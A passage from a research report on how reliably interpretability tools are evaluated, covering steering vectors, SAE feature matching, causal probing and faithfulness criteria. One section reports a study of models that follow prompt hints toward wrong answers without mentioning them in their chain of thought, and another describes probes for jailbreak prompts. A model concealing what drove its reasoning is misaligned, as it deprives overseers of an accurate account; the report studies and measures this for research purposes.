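Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more. This is mostly because a random replacement is about √2 times as far from the original vector. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio of the smaller change to the larger would be about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

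In a further test with different kinds of prompts, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but calculating *d* already involves dividing by the standard deviation, so extra noise would normally make it smaller.

The mathematical point still holds despite these problems. Steering supports a claim about a vector's effect, but it doesn't show that the vector is the only formality direction or rule out another pipeline's vector that points in a different direction. To get a unique answer, researchers have to add a condition, such as choosing the shortest vector that produces the effect, which is (1, 0) in the two-dimensional example.

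### Steering a model to mention hints

A second study compares more ways of building vectors and checks what the steering changed. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, a model may follow the hint without mentioning it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models mention such hints, all of which pointed to wrong answers.

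Each steering vector was built in four ways. Two methods took the difference between average activations, using either the model's own reasoning or text written from templates. The other two adjusted a vector by gradient descent until the model was likely to write a chosen sentence about the hint or about hints in general. Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, all four vectors raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points.

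The vectors from gradient descent were nearly perpendicular to those from average activations, with cosines within 0.04 of zero. However, these cosines come from GPQA, a harder set of science questions, where the vector from the model's own reasoning raised mentions by only 6 ± 9 points. The large effects come from a different setting. A vector built on a third dataset, BBH, provides better evidence, because it also worked on MMLU although its cosine with the MMLU vector was 0.04. But the two vectors were applied at different layers, so there was less reason to expect them to align.

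A model that mentions hints more often isn't necessarily reasoning more honestly, because it might mention hints that it didn't use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. On MMLU, this rate fell from 31% to 5% of the answers that matched the hint, while the share of answers that matched it barely changed (32% before, 35% after). On GPQA, mentions rose from 55% to 62% of answers, but the rate of unmentioned use only fell from 39% to 37%. Most of the additional mentions were in answers that hadn't followed the hint. A researcher who counted only mentions would have concluded that the vector made the model's reasoning more honest on both datasets.

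The size of the effect depended much more on which dataset the researchers applied a vector to than on which dataset they had built it from. Across datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the test dataset, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its original dataset. Shared test questions could inflate the first figure, so Nguyen and colleagues also measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions. The correlation fell to 0.75, but after Spearman's correction for noise it was consistent with 1.

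Across the four kinds of hint on GPQA, how accurately a probe predicted whether the model would mention the hint showed no relationship with how well steering worked.

### Whether matched features do the same thing

Researchers usually decide whether an SAE feature reappears across seeds by comparing directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether removing a feature and removing its match also change the network in the same way. Li used two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five SAEs from different seeds in each setting. For each of 2,560 matched pairs, Li removed each feature separately on 500 new images and computed

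output error = (squared distance between the two changes) / (squared size of the first change)

A pair passes if this error is at most 0.25. In the following table, close pairs have a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Li used the second setting to develop the test.

| Network and layer | SAE features | Close pairs | Pairs that pass | Close pairs that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
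| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% | 80% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 89% |

Almost all pairs that passed were geometrically close, but some close pairs failed, including two in five at layer 6 of DINOv2. The pass rate was much higher at layer 11 with the same number of features, but depth may not be the only reason. The layer 6 SAEs were also very dense, with 552 active features per image patch, compared with 76 in layer 11 SAEs that had half as many features.

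The test was hard to pass by chance. No feature passed with a match from an SAE whose directions were random, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches between trained features. Feature splitting across seeds explains few of the failures. When Li replaced each match with the best weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, passes at layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345.

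Most failures began at the layer where Li removed the features. There, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where *c* is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations across image patches, and *r* is the second feature's overall strength divided by the first's. Even two features with identical directions and equal strength fail if ρ is below 0.875, because they are active on different parts of the images. This formula, which doesn't require running the later layers, predicted the outcome wrongly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each main setting. In one persistent exception, the error grew from 0.18 at the edited layer to 0.45 at the output.

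When two features differ only in strength, whether they pass the test can depend on which one the researcher starts with. The error is (1 − *r*)², so a match half as strong just passes. If the researcher starts with the weaker feature instead, its match is twice as strong, so the error is 1 and the pair fails. Reporting *r* separately would therefore help a researcher detect shrinkage.

The test can't detect shrinkage that both SAEs share. Li trained every SAE with the same L1 penalty, which would tend to shrink the activations by about the same amount for every seed. Removing either feature could then leave part of the concept behind, and the effects of the two ablations would still match. Ablation transfer is a stricter test of stability because it compares effects instead of directions, but it still compares two runs of one pipeline.

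### Changing one property and leaving others alone

To find out whether an intervention leaves part of a concept behind, researchers have to measure what remains. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, do this with separately trained probes. They use two scores:

- *Completeness* is how fully the intervention changed the target property. If a researcher tries to change a subject from singular to plural, it is the probability that the separate probe then gives to "plural".
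- *Selectivity* is how little the intervention changed another property. It is 1 if the probe's probabilities for that property don't change and 0 if they change as much as possible.

They combine the two as a harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

This use of "reliability" differs from both meanings discussed at the start of the report. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness, and therefore its reliability, is close to zero. The score thus penalises shrinking an intervention too much, because an intervention that is too weak has low completeness. One that is too strong usually damages other properties.

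In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the blank, "keys". The table shows three of the methods, each applied to the final layer at the strength where it was most reliable.

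| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep: push the activation across a linear probe's boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: remove the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The published version reports a clear trade-off between completeness and selectivity for every method, but the ranking of the methods is less settled. In the preprint, a linear method was the most reliable in the last three layers, while the published version concludes that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

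More complete and reliable interventions also had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, as one would expect if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb. This effect is a more important check than completeness, because the probes that measure completeness are pipelines too. If the intervention and the probe both pick out a direction that the network doesn't use, completeness will be high but behaviour won't change.

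*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose interventions without a probe. The method pushes the activation in the direction that most increases the network's preference for one word, such as "are", over another, such as "is". It had higher reliability than earlier methods in Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M. But a small enough push in this direction raises the preference for "are" by construction, even in a network with no representation of the subject's number, so the change in the verb is not evidence that the network uses the subject's number. Researchers can learn more by checking for effects the push wasn't designed to produce, such as a later pronoun also becoming plural.

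### Prediction when the data change

Prediction tests on new data are useful when researchers can't intervene, or when they want a tool for detecting something. The new data should lack the coincidental correlations that they suspect explain the result, which a random half of the old data would share. For example, if all the harmful prompts in a dataset are long, a probe may be measuring length instead of harm. Adding short harmful prompts will expose this, but translating the existing prompts into French won't.

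SAE features seemed likely to do well on such tests. If a few features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only those features should be less likely to learn coincidences than one that uses the whole activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets. Its SAE probes used the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 of them.

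A simulated analyst tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved results. For each dataset, the analyst chose the method with the best validation score and applied it to test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the analyst chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also brought no improvement on average when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

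Eight datasets included changed test data, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On this data, logistic regression on the full activations often did better than the SAE probe, partly because the SAE probe used coincidental features. In one dataset, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE probe's eight features included one for mentions of living rooms but also one for materials in scientific experiments. On this dataset and one other, keeping only the feature whose description best fitted the task improved the score on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052.

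Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for a safety task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. They trained probes on prompts that included several jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The changed data had prompts from other sources and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful prompt.

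An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both new prompts of the familiar kind and the changed data. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on the familiar kind of prompt but clearly worse on the changed data, a drop that a random split would not have shown.

Restricting the probe to a few features was one problem, but the SAE had also lost information that mattered for the task. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, it did worse on the changed data than a probe trained on the original activations. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

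These results don't show that the SAE features are meaningless. Smith and colleagues suggest that the network may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case a good SAE would have no feature for it. The features also helped them find flaws in the dataset, such as prompts in one class ending in brackets, though Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws. Smith and colleagues fixed the flaws they found before comparing the probes, which may have helped the linear probe. After this and similar studies, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploration.

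Tests on changed data are good at exposing a fixed pattern that comes from the training data, but they expose wrong sizes only if the score is sensitive to size. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how often a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one, which doesn't change if every output is halved. An analyst who cares about size should check the slope instead, or check whether events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time.

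### Activations outside their normal range

Interventions can mislead by putting a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose a component's output is always between 4 and 6 on real prompts, and a researcher sets it to 0. Performance may collapse because later layers never learned to handle a 0, even if they don't need the information the component carries. Replacing the output with its value on another prompt keeps it in the normal range, but its combination with the other components' outputs may still be unusual.

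This problem can make a good pipeline appear to shrink its estimates. If setting heads to 0 doubles every measured effect, a pipeline that correctly estimates the effects of ordinary changes will have a slope of 2. The researcher should repeat the slope test with another way of removing heads before concluding that the pipeline is at fault.

Canby and colleagues think the problem may explain the poor scores of methods that remove a property altogether. Changing "boy" from singular to plural has a natural counterpart in "boys", but there is no English noun with its number removed. The probes that measured completeness were not trained on activations like these, so INLP's low completeness could be partly a measurement error.

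Steering can also damage the text a model generates. In the study of hints, it increased the share of repetitive or incoherent reasoning by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Khorasani and colleagues found that a language model quickly lost fluency when they fed it weighted averages of word embeddings instead of single-word embeddings, even without any other intervention. Researchers can check for such damage by measuring performance on unrelated text and by steering with the same strength in random directions.

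### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Even when an intervention stays close to normal inputs, researchers have to decide what counts as a faithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares three criteria for explanations that say which parts of an input mattered:

- *Sufficiency* is how much the model's score falls when only the selected parts remain. A small fall is good.
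- *Comprehensiveness* is how much the score falls when the selected parts are removed. A large fall is good.
- *Infidelity* applies to explanations that give each part a number. It is the average squared difference between the changes in score that the numbers predict and the actual changes. A small value is good.

The paper proves that any two of these criteria can produce the opposite rankings mentioned earlier. For example, suppose a classifier gives the review "truly great, superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. With only "great" left, the probability is 0.70, and with only "truly" left, it is 0.50, so "great" is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing "great" lowers the probability only to 0.85, because "superb" makes up for it. Removing "truly" lowers it to 0.75, so "truly" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and neither measurement is wrong.

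The criteria also respond differently to shrinkage. If a pipeline halves all its importance scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't change, because the highest-scoring words stay the same, but infidelity does. For example, if removing a word lowers the probability by 0.2 and the halved score predicts a fall of 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 instead of 0.

The paper argues that the criterion should depend on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its principal reasons. The paper finds that the rules and purpose of these notices settle only some of the choices. It covers explanations of single decisions in terms of their inputs, but circuits raise the same issue. Researchers should choose the criterion, like the data split, before they see the scores.
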